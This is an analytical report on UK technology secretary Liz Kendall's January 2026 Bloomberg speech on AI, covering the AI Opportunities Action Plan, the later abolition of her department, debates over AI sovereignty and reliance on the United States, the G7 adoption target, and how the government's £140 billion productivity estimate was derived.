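# Liz Kendall's first AI speech as UK technology secretary, 28 January 2026

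## The speech, the speaker and the government behind it

On Wednesday 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave her first speech on artificial intelligence (AI) since taking the job. She spoke at Bloomberg's London headquarters under the title "Winning for Britain on AI". She described AI as the engine of both economic power and hard power (the use of military force or economic pressure to get a state's way), and said she wanted Britain to adopt it faster than any other G7 country. She also said that some jobs would be lost. The text is on the government's website as *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026).

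Kendall mostly restated existing policy in the speech, but she also made four new announcements. Within six months Britain had a new prime minister, Kendall had left the government and her department no longer existed, so other ministers are now responsible for what she promised.

### Kendall and her department

Kendall is the Labour MP for Leicester West. She joined Keir Starmer's government in July 2024 as Work and Pensions Secretary, in charge of benefits and employment support. In that post she launched the Youth Guarantee, a promise that every young person should be earning or learning (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). She also co-chaired the child poverty taskforce that scrapped the two-child limit on benefits. Starmer made her technology secretary in his September 2025 reshuffle and moved her predecessor, Peter Kyle, to the business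 department.

She spoke in her new role at the party conference that autumn. *Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary Liz Kendall's Speech at Labour Party Conference* (2025) opens with British discoveries from Edward Jenner's vaccine to the genetic code. In it she promised "a future that works for all", a phrase she used again at Bloomberg. She was open about having no technical training. She told the Bloomberg audience that she had studied history, and she drew on it for her argument about which countries gain most from new technologies.

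Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, less than three years before the speech. Its work included research funding, broadband, cyber security, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds websites and apps for the rest of the state. It was also the lead department for AI. It paid for computers that researchers could use, ran training programmes with technology companies and housed the AI Security Institute, whose staff test frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time). Kendall was therefore responsible for carrying out a good part of what the speech covered, but on jobs she depended on colleagues because employment support, education and tax belonged to other departments.

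### The plan behind the speech

The speech marked a year since the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kendall shortened to the AI Action Plan. In July 2024, weeks after Labour won the general election, Kyle had commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who then chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA. Clifford's 50 recommendations came out on 13 January 2025, and the government agreed to take all of them forward. Kyle (2025) put this plan first when he told a City audience, in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, how the government had begun to act on what business wanted.

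It opens with what Clifford called foundations, which are data, skilled people and compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems). It then turns to the adoption of AI by firms, public services and workers, and ends with support for British AI companies. The day after Kendall's speech, the government published a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), with forewords by Starmer and Kendall. Starmer wrote that the purpose had been to shape the change AI brings as well as respond to it. Kendall's foreword follows her speech closely, reusing whole sentences, and repeats her claim that three-quarters of the actions were complete.

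### The order of the argument

Kendall began with the stakes, then turned to the benefits: faster treatment for stroke patients, quicker diagnosis of prostate cancer, and AI tutors for disadvantaged children in Leicester. She listed British strengths, including the universities, a large store of public data, light-touch regulation and the AI Security Institute, and said they equipped the country to set standards for how others use AI. She then reported on the Action Plan's first year and set out several measures for start-ups, conceding that Britain too often loses them to the United States.

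About halfway through the speech, Kendall changed direction. In 2025 Kyle had told an audience that Britain was "starting from a good place", third in AI behind the United States and China. He had also quoted Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thought the country was in a "Goldilocks" moment. Kendall repeated the quotation and the ranking, but she was not content with third place. Some people had told her to be pleased or even grateful for it, and she answered that nobody runs their fastest race to come third. She did not think Britain should try to build more data centres than the two leaders, so she chose to compete on AI adoption instead. Her approach to spending drew on British Olympic sport, where funders had given the most money to the sports already doing best.

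The rest of the speech was about public confidence and work. Kendall argued that the whole effort depended on people believing the technology was safe and on the government supporting them through the change. As proof of good faith, she cited her demand that Elon Musk and his company X stop the chatbot Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of women and children. She said some jobs would disappear and others would replace them, and announced a unit to study these changes and a larger training programme. She ended by calling optimism the country's most valuable commodity.

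The official text breaks off twice at a bracketed note, "political content removed". Ministers' speeches appear on the government's website at public expense, so civil servants cut passages of party argument before publishing them. The first gap comes after the promise to win for Britain, and the second after the line that change is inevitable but its consequences are not. Both times the text resumes with a pledge to help people through the change. Kendall probably used the missing passages to contrast Labour with its opponents, though this is a guess based on where the gaps fall. If so, the published version lacks the partisan part of her case on jobs.

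### What was new that day

The words "I can today announce", or something very close to them, come four times.

Kendall announced that the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to invest in and support UK AI companies, would be a separate team working with "maximum autonomy". The government had already made the unit and its budget public.

She also created a Future of Work Unit inside DSIT to gather evidence on AI and employment and coordinate other departments. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) had already made such a unit a key recommendation of its Pissarides Review in January 2025.

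The government raised its training target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million by 2030 and added new partners, including the NHS and several business associations. Starmer had set the lower target in June 2025, in a press release titled *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*.

The £27 million for TechLocal has the weakest claim to being new. Kendall called TechLocal a new programme to help people, particularly women, into entry-level technology jobs. But UKTN's *Government launches £187m TechFirst programme* (2025) had listed it the previous June as an £18 million strand of a larger skills scheme, TechFirst. DSIT's press release for the speech, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, includes the £27 million in TechFirst's total, which it still gives as £187 million, so TechLocal's share had grown without any increase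 in the overall budget.

Almost everything else restated earlier policy: the AI Growth Zones (areas the government designates for data centres), the new supercomputer for Edinburgh, the National Data Library, and the tax changes for start-ups from the last Budget. Kendall gave the wrong date for one item, saying the government had launched its Modern Industrial Strategy in November 2025, while the progress report published the day after the speech gives June. It is less clear whether the G7 aim was new. Kendall described it as an ambition on which the government was already acting, but MLex's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026) treated it as a new goal.

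### How the press covered it

DSIT's press release, issued on the morning of the speech, led with free training, although Kendall reached the subject only near the end. Several outlets also led with the training. Among them, bne IntelliNews' *UK government launches free AI training to upskill 10mn workers by 2030* (2026) mentioned that Starmer was due to leave for China the same day, and eWeek's *UK Launches Free AI Training for Every Adult in the Country* included doubts from a think tank and the professional body for IT about how much short courses could achieve.

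The New Statesman published its criticism before Kendall spoke. In *Liz Kendall’s (almost) all-American AI school*, its pseudonymous columnist, The Pygge (2026), found that US companies provided all but one of the recommended courses. The columnist was also sceptical of the release's figure of £140 billion a year for what wider use of AI could add.

The Guardian led on job losses. MLex, a news service that covers regulation for companies and lawyers, focused on the Action Plan. Some of the plan's 50 actions fall to regulators, who are supposed to build up their expertise in AI and promote its use in their sectors. MLex could not tell whether the government was counting any of these actions as complete, a question the general press did not pursue.

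### What became of the office

Kendall said at Bloomberg that she would return to Britain's role in the world. She did so on 28 April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. On 8 June, six weeks before she left office, she returned to adoption in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) and again called AI the engine of economic and hard power.

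Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and Kendall announced her departure the same day. In her parting statement, which Young reports, she defended Sovereign AI, a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a ban on social media for under-16s. Burnham broke up DSIT immediately, although technology firms had protested at reports that he might.

The first accounts made it look like a merger. On 21 July Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) had DSIT joining the Department for Business and Trade, with the digital work returning to the culture department. A fact sheet the next day, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), corrected the picture for AI, because AI strategy and the AI Security Institute were going to the centre of government. Three ministers gave a fuller breakdown in a letter of 8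 September to the Commons science committee, and Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported what was in it. Taken together, the fact sheet and the letter give this division:

| New home | Secretary of state | Work taken over from DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes the core of the Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh | AI strategy, the AI Security Institute, AI in the Civil Service |
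| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds | AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics; science and research |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy | Digital skills, cyber security, broadband, online safety, the Government Digital Service |
| Prime minister's office and Treasury jointly | – | The AI Economics Institute |

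As the last row shows, the AI Economics Institute, a government research body on AI's economic effects, absorbed the Future of Work Unit in June.

Kanishka Narayan, who had been Kendall's junior minister for AI and online safety, became minister for AI. He is the first holder of that post to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). He works across both Haigh's office and Reynolds's department, and he leads a new AI Taskforce that is to direct the government's AI strategy and bring AI into public services. Its chair is Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who had just stepped down as science minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Taskforce is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small unit with a direct line to the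 prime minister. The AI Taskforce has less simple reporting lines, with Vallance reporting to Burnham and the Taskforce reporting to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the Civil Service. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names a third person in charge, the official Ollie Ilott.

Ministers defended the break-up by arguing that technology is not a separate sector of the economy, so the work belongs in the departments that deal with industry, culture and public services. The argument has some force for AI, which now has a minister who attends cabinet and a team working alongside the prime minister. But Kendall also attended cabinet, and as a secretary of state she had her own department and budget. Narayan has to share responsibility for AI with three secretaries of state and the Treasury.

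In July, peers used an urgent question to ask what would happen to the money and the plans, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The Commons committee followed with a session on 15 September, and UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the president of the Royal Society and the head of a lobby group for start-ups among its witnesses. By then, nearly two months after the abolition, ministers had admitted in their letter that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department, and Koopman found that some DSIT staff did not yet know where they would be working.

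## The claim that AI is the engine of economic and hard power

Kendall told her Bloomberg audience that AI now drives economic and hard power, and that states already use chips and AI supply chains against one another. She argued that Britain, third behind the United States and China, could not depend entirely on other countries for AI, especially in defence, financial services and healthcare. But she did not think Britain should try to build more data centres than the two leaders, so she chose to compete on adoption. She gave little evidence for these claims in January. In April she made the same case at greater length at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), and said more about military force.

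### Growth and force

The economic half of the claim is easier to check, but it is still a forecast, and the evidence so far is thinner than the word "engine" suggests. Kendall said the British AI sector had grown 23 times faster than the economy as a whole, but that figure doesn't measure how AI products affect the rest of the economy. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* lists studies in which AI raised productivity by 14% or 15% among customer support staff and by 26% among software developers, and increased marketing output by 50%. For whole economies, Stanford HAI, the institute that produces the report, judged the evidence early and mixed. Investors are betting on much larger gains. Companies worldwide put $582 billion into AI in 2025, more than twice the total for 2024.

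Kendall offered almost no support at Bloomberg for the claim that AI is the engine of hard power. She mentioned defence three times, each time in a list of sectors, and never spoke of armed forces or weapons. The government had made the military case in its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which treated advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence, as Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) recount in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper for the foreign affairs think tank Chatham House.

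At RUSI, Kendall said that the countries that harness AI would build "far more powerful militaries", and compared AI with the navies, railways and power grids of earlier great powers. She mentioned American spending on drones and autonomous warfare. Her best evidence was the US company Anthropic's announcement earlier that month that its Mythos model could discover new weaknesses in software, which the AI Security Institute had tested and confirmed. A state with such a tool can break into a rival's systems, or fix its own before the rival gets in.

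The military argument fits awkwardly with the choice to compete on adoption. RUSI's February 2026 commentary *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that a model close to the best is good enough for the great majority of uses, in factories, hospitals or shipping. It makes an exception for certain military tasks, where a few milliseconds' advantage over an adversary may matter. So adoption is a sound strategy for growth but a weaker one for military power, because Britain would need the very best systems for those tasks and would mostly have to buy them from the United States. Kendall did not discuss this in either speech.

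### Chips as bargaining chips

Her claim about supply chains is better supported. The United States has cut China off from chip-design software, one of several cases in Liu's (2026) *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. In another case, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

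As the Korean case suggests, this kind of pressure can lose its effect with repeated use. Something similar has happened in China. After Washington tightened its controls on one of Nvidia's chips, official Nvidia exports to China paused and Huawei became the country's main source of AI computing power, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. But the controls may still have hurt Chinese companies, whose share of the world's AI compute Epoch AI put at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling.

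US allies have less reason than they once did to feel exempt from supply-chain pressure. After Donald Trump put sanctions on the International Criminal Court in 2025, its officials lost access to their email, as Martin (2026) recalls in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, a survey of the British debate for The House magazine. In 2026 the US government temporarily limited access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that this was apparently done at the president's sole discretion and that it alarmed Europeans. In her January speech Kendall could present supply-chain pressure as something other countries did to each other, but that was harder to do by July.

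### Third in the world

Kendall cited no ranking to support her claim that Britain is in third place. The government had been using a version of the claim for at least a year. In his foreword to the January 2025 *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Kyle called Britain the third largest AI market in the world, but market size is weak evidence of skill or power.

Two well-known indexes try to measure something broader, and by January 2026 neither ranked Britain third. The Global AI Index, from the news company Tortoise, scores countries on investment, innovation and implementation. Britain held third place from the first edition in 2019 until 2023, when Singapore overtook it. Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index* reported that Britain had plenty of talent and research but lacked systems and infrastructure. Britain was still fourth in the 2024 edition.

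The other index is Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The edition published in 2024 placed Britain third, which may be why the claim was revived. The next edition appeared on 24 November 2025, two months before the Bloomberg speech. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. India came third and Britain fifth. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US* described this as a small British improvement, from sixth the year before. Since the previous edition had placed Britain third, its rank probably changed because the method did.

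Kendall has better support on funding. Stanford HAI ranks Britain third for private AI investment in 2025, ahead of France and Canada, and second for newly funded AI companies, ahead of China.

| Measure | United States | China | Britain | Britain's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index, 2024 | 100 | 54 | 30 | 4th |
| Stanford vibrancy score, data for 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 16.64 | 5th |
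| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $5.9 billion | 3rd |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 172 | 2nd |

The gaps between countries matter more than their rankings. American AI companies raised over 48 times as much private money as British ones. The investment figures make China look closer to Britain than it is, because they leave out state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The business magazine Raconteur observed that the country in third place on the Global AI Index is "never close" to the top two. The countries behind the top two are close together, with only six points separating Singapore in third place from Canada in eighth in the scores that the journalist Coughlin listed. Britain is near the front of this second group, and could gain or lose a place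 or two without much changing.

### What Britain could build for itself

Those gaps support Kendall's view of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips. That is several times what all Chinese companies hold combined. Chatham House's July paper also advised against trying to outbuild the leaders, arguing that money is short, British energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. It suggested a more modest target of enough capacity in the UK to run the AI models that critical services rely on, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and joint projects with other countries.

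Kendall set no such target at Bloomberg. She said Britain was securing its own "sovereign AI capability" but did not say what would count as having it. Britain still has far to go in the sectors she named. The NHS and the Ministry of Defence rely on Amazon's cloud services, as do the tax authority, the police and the courts. Dan Howl of BCS, the professional body for IT, told Martin that this was "an acute dependency" whose risks nobody was assessing well enough.

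Moving the machines to Britain would only partly help. The Action Plan sorts compute into public capacity, private capacity located in the UK, and capacity abroad that Britain reaches through partners. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data wherever they store it. A hospital using a US-owned data centre in Wales would be protected if a cable were cut, but a US court could still order the owner to hand over the hospital's data. Chatham House found that worry about this law was growing even among American allies.

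### The speech at RUSI

On 28 April Kendall addressed the question of who controls AI. She began with two "truths": the geopolitical settlement of the past 40 years had broken down, and technology was disrupting economies and societies in ways that few had imagined. She argued that each reinforced the other, because rival states hurry to build new technologies first and a lead in one often brings a lead in the next. Control of AI was also becoming more concentrated. She said five companies held 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier.

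She gave no source for the figure, but it very probably came from Epoch AI, which had estimated three weeks before the speech that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of global AI compute. Its chart of the share over time shows 63% in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. An Epoch AI newsletter has lower figures for the same dates, about 60% and about two-thirds. Both earlier figures date from the start of 2024, more than two years before Kendall spoke, so the concentration is real but is growing more slowly than she implied.

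Owning compute is also not quite the same as controlling it, because all the companies except Meta rent part of their capacity to others. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute through such rentals. The estimate omits smuggled chips, and it converts different chips to a common unit by their rated speed, which is a rough guide to their performance. None of these caveats is large enough to undermine her main point. She did not mention that all five companies are American.

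Kendall then said that by AI sovereignty the government meant reducing Britain's heaviest dependencies in areas of strategic importance, while still buying the best technology and welcoming foreign investment. She contrasted this with countries that want to own everything from the energy supply to the finished applications, and said Britain would not "pull up the drawbridge". To have leverage, it must become "an indispensable partner". For that she proposed to back more British AI companies, including through a new plan for AI hardware, and to work more closely with other "middle powers".

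The term "middle power" comes from diplomacy. In its February paper, Chatham House defines middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still hope to influence how people develop, use and govern the technology. The term had become fashionable that winter. About a week before the Bloomberg speech, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition", and called on middle powers to coordinate. The audience gave him a standing ovation, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*.

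Most of what Kendall listed under this heading already existed. She cited agreements with France, Germany, Canada and Japan, and the only sum she gave for any of them was £6 million, for a quantum technology project with Germany. She also suggested joint investment in parts of the AI industry where several countries have an edge, modelled on a 13-country group that already works together on quantum technology. Her other suggestion was shared work on security, starting with guidance on testing AI models, which an international network of AI security institutes chaired by Britain was to publish in July.

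Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four options for these countries: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Kendall's plan combined specialising with sharing. She insisted that none of it weakened the relationship with the United States, although Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech* described the speech as an apparent shift away from American technology. In the Chatham House paper, aligning means committing fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. Kendall wanted to keep the access without making that commitment.

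### The trouble with a race

Kendall spoke of a race in both speeches, and some analysts think the metaphor does harm. Chatham House (2026), in a March report on international AI governance, found that coordination had become close to impossible because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. A race makes this worse because governments won't wait for safety work to catch up if they believe their rivals will use any delay to get ahead. Liu argues that the metaphor itself is wrong, because the supply chain for AI runs through so many countries that no single power can win the race. In Liu's view, governments that believe otherwise waste money trying to copy one another.

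British critics have worried more about where AI policy is heading. Pia Hüsch of RUSI, quoted in The Digital Insider's January 2025 coverage of the Action Plan, welcomed the investment but saw economic growth displacing the previous government's attention to safety and regulation. In April 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, published *Acceleration is not a strategy* by Carsten Jung and Roa Powell. Jung said policymakers were speeding up adoption without asking where it was leading, and that the likely result was more inequality and more concentrated power.

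Kendall replied to part of this at RUSI. She argued that safety work was a way of "future proofing" AI, and that the AI Security Institute made Britain useful to its allies. She answered calls for a pause in AI development, some of them from Parliament, by saying that a pause would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other nations would exploit the technology while Britain stood still. Another point in her favour is that a country racing to use AI puts less pressure on safety than one racing to build the most powerful model.

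Her argument works well against a pause by Britain alone. It does not address a pause agreed by several countries, which is a noticeable gap for a minister who had just spent much of a speech on the value of acting with allies. It also does not answer Jung's complaint about the pace and purpose of adoption, which is what Kendall had chosen to compete on.

### Sovereignty over imported technology

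Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who later worked in Silicon Valley, was blunter in an interview that Martin cites. He called the British debate on AI sovereignty "slightly dishonest" and of "marginal relevance", and said the country's energy was too expensive. Researchers at Chatham House take sovereignty more seriously, but conclude in their February paper that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient in AI.

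The usual reply is to redefine sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute argues that it should mean the ability to act with "agency and choice", and that trying to do everything at home is too slow and too expensive. Its director of science and technology, Keegan McBride, told Martin that some dependence was fine as long as Britain also built technologies that others depend on. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who studies how states use economic networks as weapons, similarly advised smaller powers to find alternative suppliers where they can and think hard about what they could withhold if pressured.

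This definition is sensible, but Britain may not meet it. The standard example of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Britain has no obvious equivalent. At RUSI, Kendall cited the chip designer Arm, whose designs are in almost every smartphone. At Bloomberg, she counted Demis Hassabis among the country's strengths, but Google has owned his company, DeepMind, since 2014. IPPR's *Locked in*, published in November 2026, concluded that even after ambitious reform Britain was unlikely to control such a chokepoint on its own, and that its best course was to pool what it had with other middle powers. Liu's example of how pooling might work is chips that use light. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different part for them, so no one country can coerce the others.

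By the autumn, six months after the RUSI speech, two bodies thought the government still lacked a plan for AI sovereignty and wanted one as well as a definition. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged the government to draw up a plan and warned that Britain might otherwise become a "high-value" customer for other countries' AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The trade body UKAI called the existing approach too fragmented and wanted a single plan in the autumn Budget (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*).

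### The American tie

Events since April have most strengthened the objection that Britain is too close to the United States to carry out the policy. At RUSI, Kendall said the government remained committed to the Tech Prosperity Deal, which the two countries had signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The deal covered nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI, and technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. It stalled almost at once. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) attributes this to disputes over farm products, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social media sites and online marketplaces earn from British users. In October, Kirkwood found that talks had tentatively resumed, but the disputes over tax and online safety remained unsettled.

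So far Britain has given up less than the critics feared. It has kept the tax, and in June 2026 it announced its ban on social media for under-16s despite a warning from the US Embassy about the burden on American firms. But in August the Burnham government said it was willing to "discuss" the tax, and Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Kirkwood thinks the government may be ready to make concessions.

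Kendall's defence at RUSI was that "stronger nations make for better allies". Others agree that Britain need not choose between sovereignty and its alliance with the United States. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, accepts that buying the most advanced American defence technology means giving up some sovereignty, but argues that Britain can develop its own AI for the armed forces without losing the alliance. Few of the people Martin interviewed expected Washington to cut Britain off completely, since the damage to American business would be enormous.

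A smaller restriction could still do a lot of harm. IPPR reports that the US government has asked AI companies to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute. Kendall had presented the institute as one of Britain's best claims to being indispensable, and cited its tests of Mythos as proof. Those tests were possible because an American company let British officials examine its model.

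## The aim to be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7

Kendall wanted Britain to become "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7", whose other members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. She argued for this by citing economic history and British success at the Olympics. The history is mostly sound, but the Olympic comparison fits less well. The speech also gave no way to tell which country was ahead.

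### The lesson from history

Kendall said the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies (those, such as steam or electricity, that change work across most of the economy) were the ones that adopted them most broadly and deeply, which created demand for more innovation. She said these countries "weren't just" the ones that made the first discovery, so she allowed that inventors could do well too. The government was less careful by June, when its *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) claimed that most of the benefits of earlier technologies went to the best adopters and not to the developers.

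Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which tries to explain why one leading economy overtakes another. Ding thinks a country gains more as a general-purpose technology spreads through many ordinary industries over decades than it does by dominating a new industry early on. Under an older theory, a country gets ahead through that early dominance, for example in cotton textiles, by collecting the profits before its rivals catch up. Ding thinks spreading a technology depends mainly on skills, and that a country needs large numbers of competent engineers who can fit the technology to a particular workplace more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

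Ding's main cases are the three industrial revolutions. Britain in the early nineteenth century had plenty of mechanics who could build and adapt machinery, although France had the better scientific schools. Germany later led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across its factories. In the 1980s Japan took over much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to computers spreading further through the American economy.

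Three cases are few, and each has rival explanations, such as the United States' huge home market in the late nineteenth century and Japan's property crash in the 1990s. It is also hard to separate the effects of adopting a technology from those of inventing it, since Britain pioneered the steam engine and Americans built much of the computer industry.

AI may also give Britain less time to build a lead than the earlier technologies did, because British and French firms alike can start using a new American model on the day of its release. A country that adopts a technology it does not own must pay for it and can lose access, as the temporary American limits on new models in 2026 showed.

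Some recent evidence supports Kendall. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared AI use in the United States and Europe. They begin by noting that output per hour rose by 85% in the United States between 1995 and 2025, but by only 29% in the euro area. Earlier researchers had linked the difference to both making and using computers, so it is unclear which mattered more. For AI, they found that American industries where 10 percentage points more workers used it had gained an extra 2.9 points of productivity growth since 2022, relative to their earlier trends. They stress that this does not prove AI was the cause.

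### From one gold medal to 29

Kendall said that Britain won one gold medal at the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta and finished 36th in the medal table. It won 29 golds in London in 2012 and came second in Rio in 2016. She attributed much of this improvement to money and to the "no compromise" approach to sharing it out.

The approach was harsh. UK Sport, the public body that funds elite athletes, allocated money according to each sport's chances of winning medals and cut off sports with poor prospects. Basketball lost its funding although many young people play it, and badminton lost its funding just after a British pair won bronze in Rio. The medals followed, but UK Sport was also spending far more in total. It spent about £264 million on Olympic sports in the four years before London 2012, compared with about £59 million before Sydney 2000. Britain also had home advantage in 2012. It is therefore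 hard to say how much of the improvement came from concentrating the money and how much from having more of it.

Even if concentration was the main reason for the medals, it is a better way to climb a medal table than to raise an adoption rate. A few hundred athletes can win all of a country's medals, whereas an adoption rate counts every firm or worker equally. Kendall wanted to favour sectors such as life sciences and financial services, but the firms furthest behind are in other sectors. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, the survey behind the government's starting figures, 43% of information and communication firms used AI, as did 21% of those in finance and property. Around nine in ten firms in construction, transport and hospitality neither used it nor planned to. A government that wanted to raise the national rate quickly would start with those three sectors.

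The Olympic method of funding the leaders is a poor way to win on adoption, but it could still produce more growth. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate that AI can speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, computing and similar services, but only between about 10% and 30% in farming, mining and construction. An extra bank using AI well is therefore probably worth more to the economy than an extra building firm doing the same.

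In June, Kendall repeated the comparison in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* to argue for backing British AI companies. She wrongly dated the Atlanta games to 1992, but the comparison fits this argument better, because investors in start-ups expect a few big winners to pay for the rest.

### Where Britain started

The government published three figures on the day of the speech to show how much progress was still needed. About 1 in 6 British businesses used AI in mid-2025, 21% of workers felt confident using it at work, and micro businesses (those with fewer than 10 staff) were 45% less likely to adopt it than large ones.

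The first figure comes from DSIT's survey, for which researchers telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees between February and early May 2025. They spoke to whoever was in charge of technology, so they would have missed staff who used chatbots without telling anyone. They found that 16% of firms used AI and another 5% planned to. Just over half of all firms surveyed thought AI was not relevant to them.

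The 45% comes from a different survey, by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), according to a note at the end of the press release, *Free AI training for all*. That survey put adoption at 24.3% for micro businesses and 44.4% for large ones. In DSIT's survey the rates were 14% and 36%, which would make micro businesses about 61% less likely than large ones to use AI. The release therefore combined two surveys with different adoption rates. Micro businesses in the ONS survey were more likely to use AI than the average firm in DSIT's.

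The 21% is harder to trace. It may come from *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), a study based on research by the polling company Ipsos between November 2023 and March 2025. If so, the figure was at least ten months old when the government published it.

Adoption has since risen. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with 10 or more employees used at least one AI technology, up from 12% in September 2023. The rate was 28% for micro businesses and 49% for the largest firms, and the gap between them had hardly narrowed. Most of this use is shallow. The average adopter used 1.6 kinds of AI, up from 1.4 in 2023, and only 10% of adopters with 10 or more staff said they used AI extensively. The ONS survey leaves out banks and insurers, which are among the firms most likely to use AI.

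### Where the £140 billion comes from

The press release put the potential gain from wider adoption at up to £140 billion a year, the figure that the New Statesman's columnist doubted. DSIT explained the calculation in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026). It started from a model by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They multiplied the gain from using AI on a suitable task, which they put at 30%, by the share of suitable tasks and the share of firms that use AI heavily.

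The last of these is a guess about the future, so they tried three speeds. AI could spread slowly, as electricity did, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. For Britain this gives an extra 0.39, 0.97 or 1.27 percentage points of productivity growth a year. DSIT then worked out what that would mean for the size of the economy in 2030. For the middle speed the steps are:

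1. Growth of 0.97% a year for ten years makes productivity 10.1% higher by 2034.
2. The share of firms using AI heavily rises from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. If it grows by the same proportion each year, it reaches 19.2% in 2030.
3. Since 19.2 is 40.8% of 47, DSIT assumes that 40.8% of the productivity gain has arrived by 2030, or about 4.1%.
4. DSIT expects the economy to produce about £2,840 billion in 2030, and 4.1% of that is roughly £117 billion.

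The same steps give £55 billion for the slow case and £140 billion for the fast one. So the release quoted the top of the range, which depends on AI spreading through firms as fast as mobile phones did. DSIT calls the estimate "highly uncertain".

Some of the assumptions are shaky. Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable British data on heavy use, so they estimated it from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The ONS results suggest that progress may be slower. If 35% of firms use AI and 10% of those use it extensively, about 3.5% of firms are heavy users, but even DSIT's slow path requires about 7% by 2026. The definitions differ and the ONS question is new, so this is only a rough check.

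Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The OECD economists assumed that language models would be no better than those of 2023, though the medium and fast cases included extra software built on top. Models have improved a great deal since then, so if firms learn to use them, the gain on each task could be much larger than the economists assumed.

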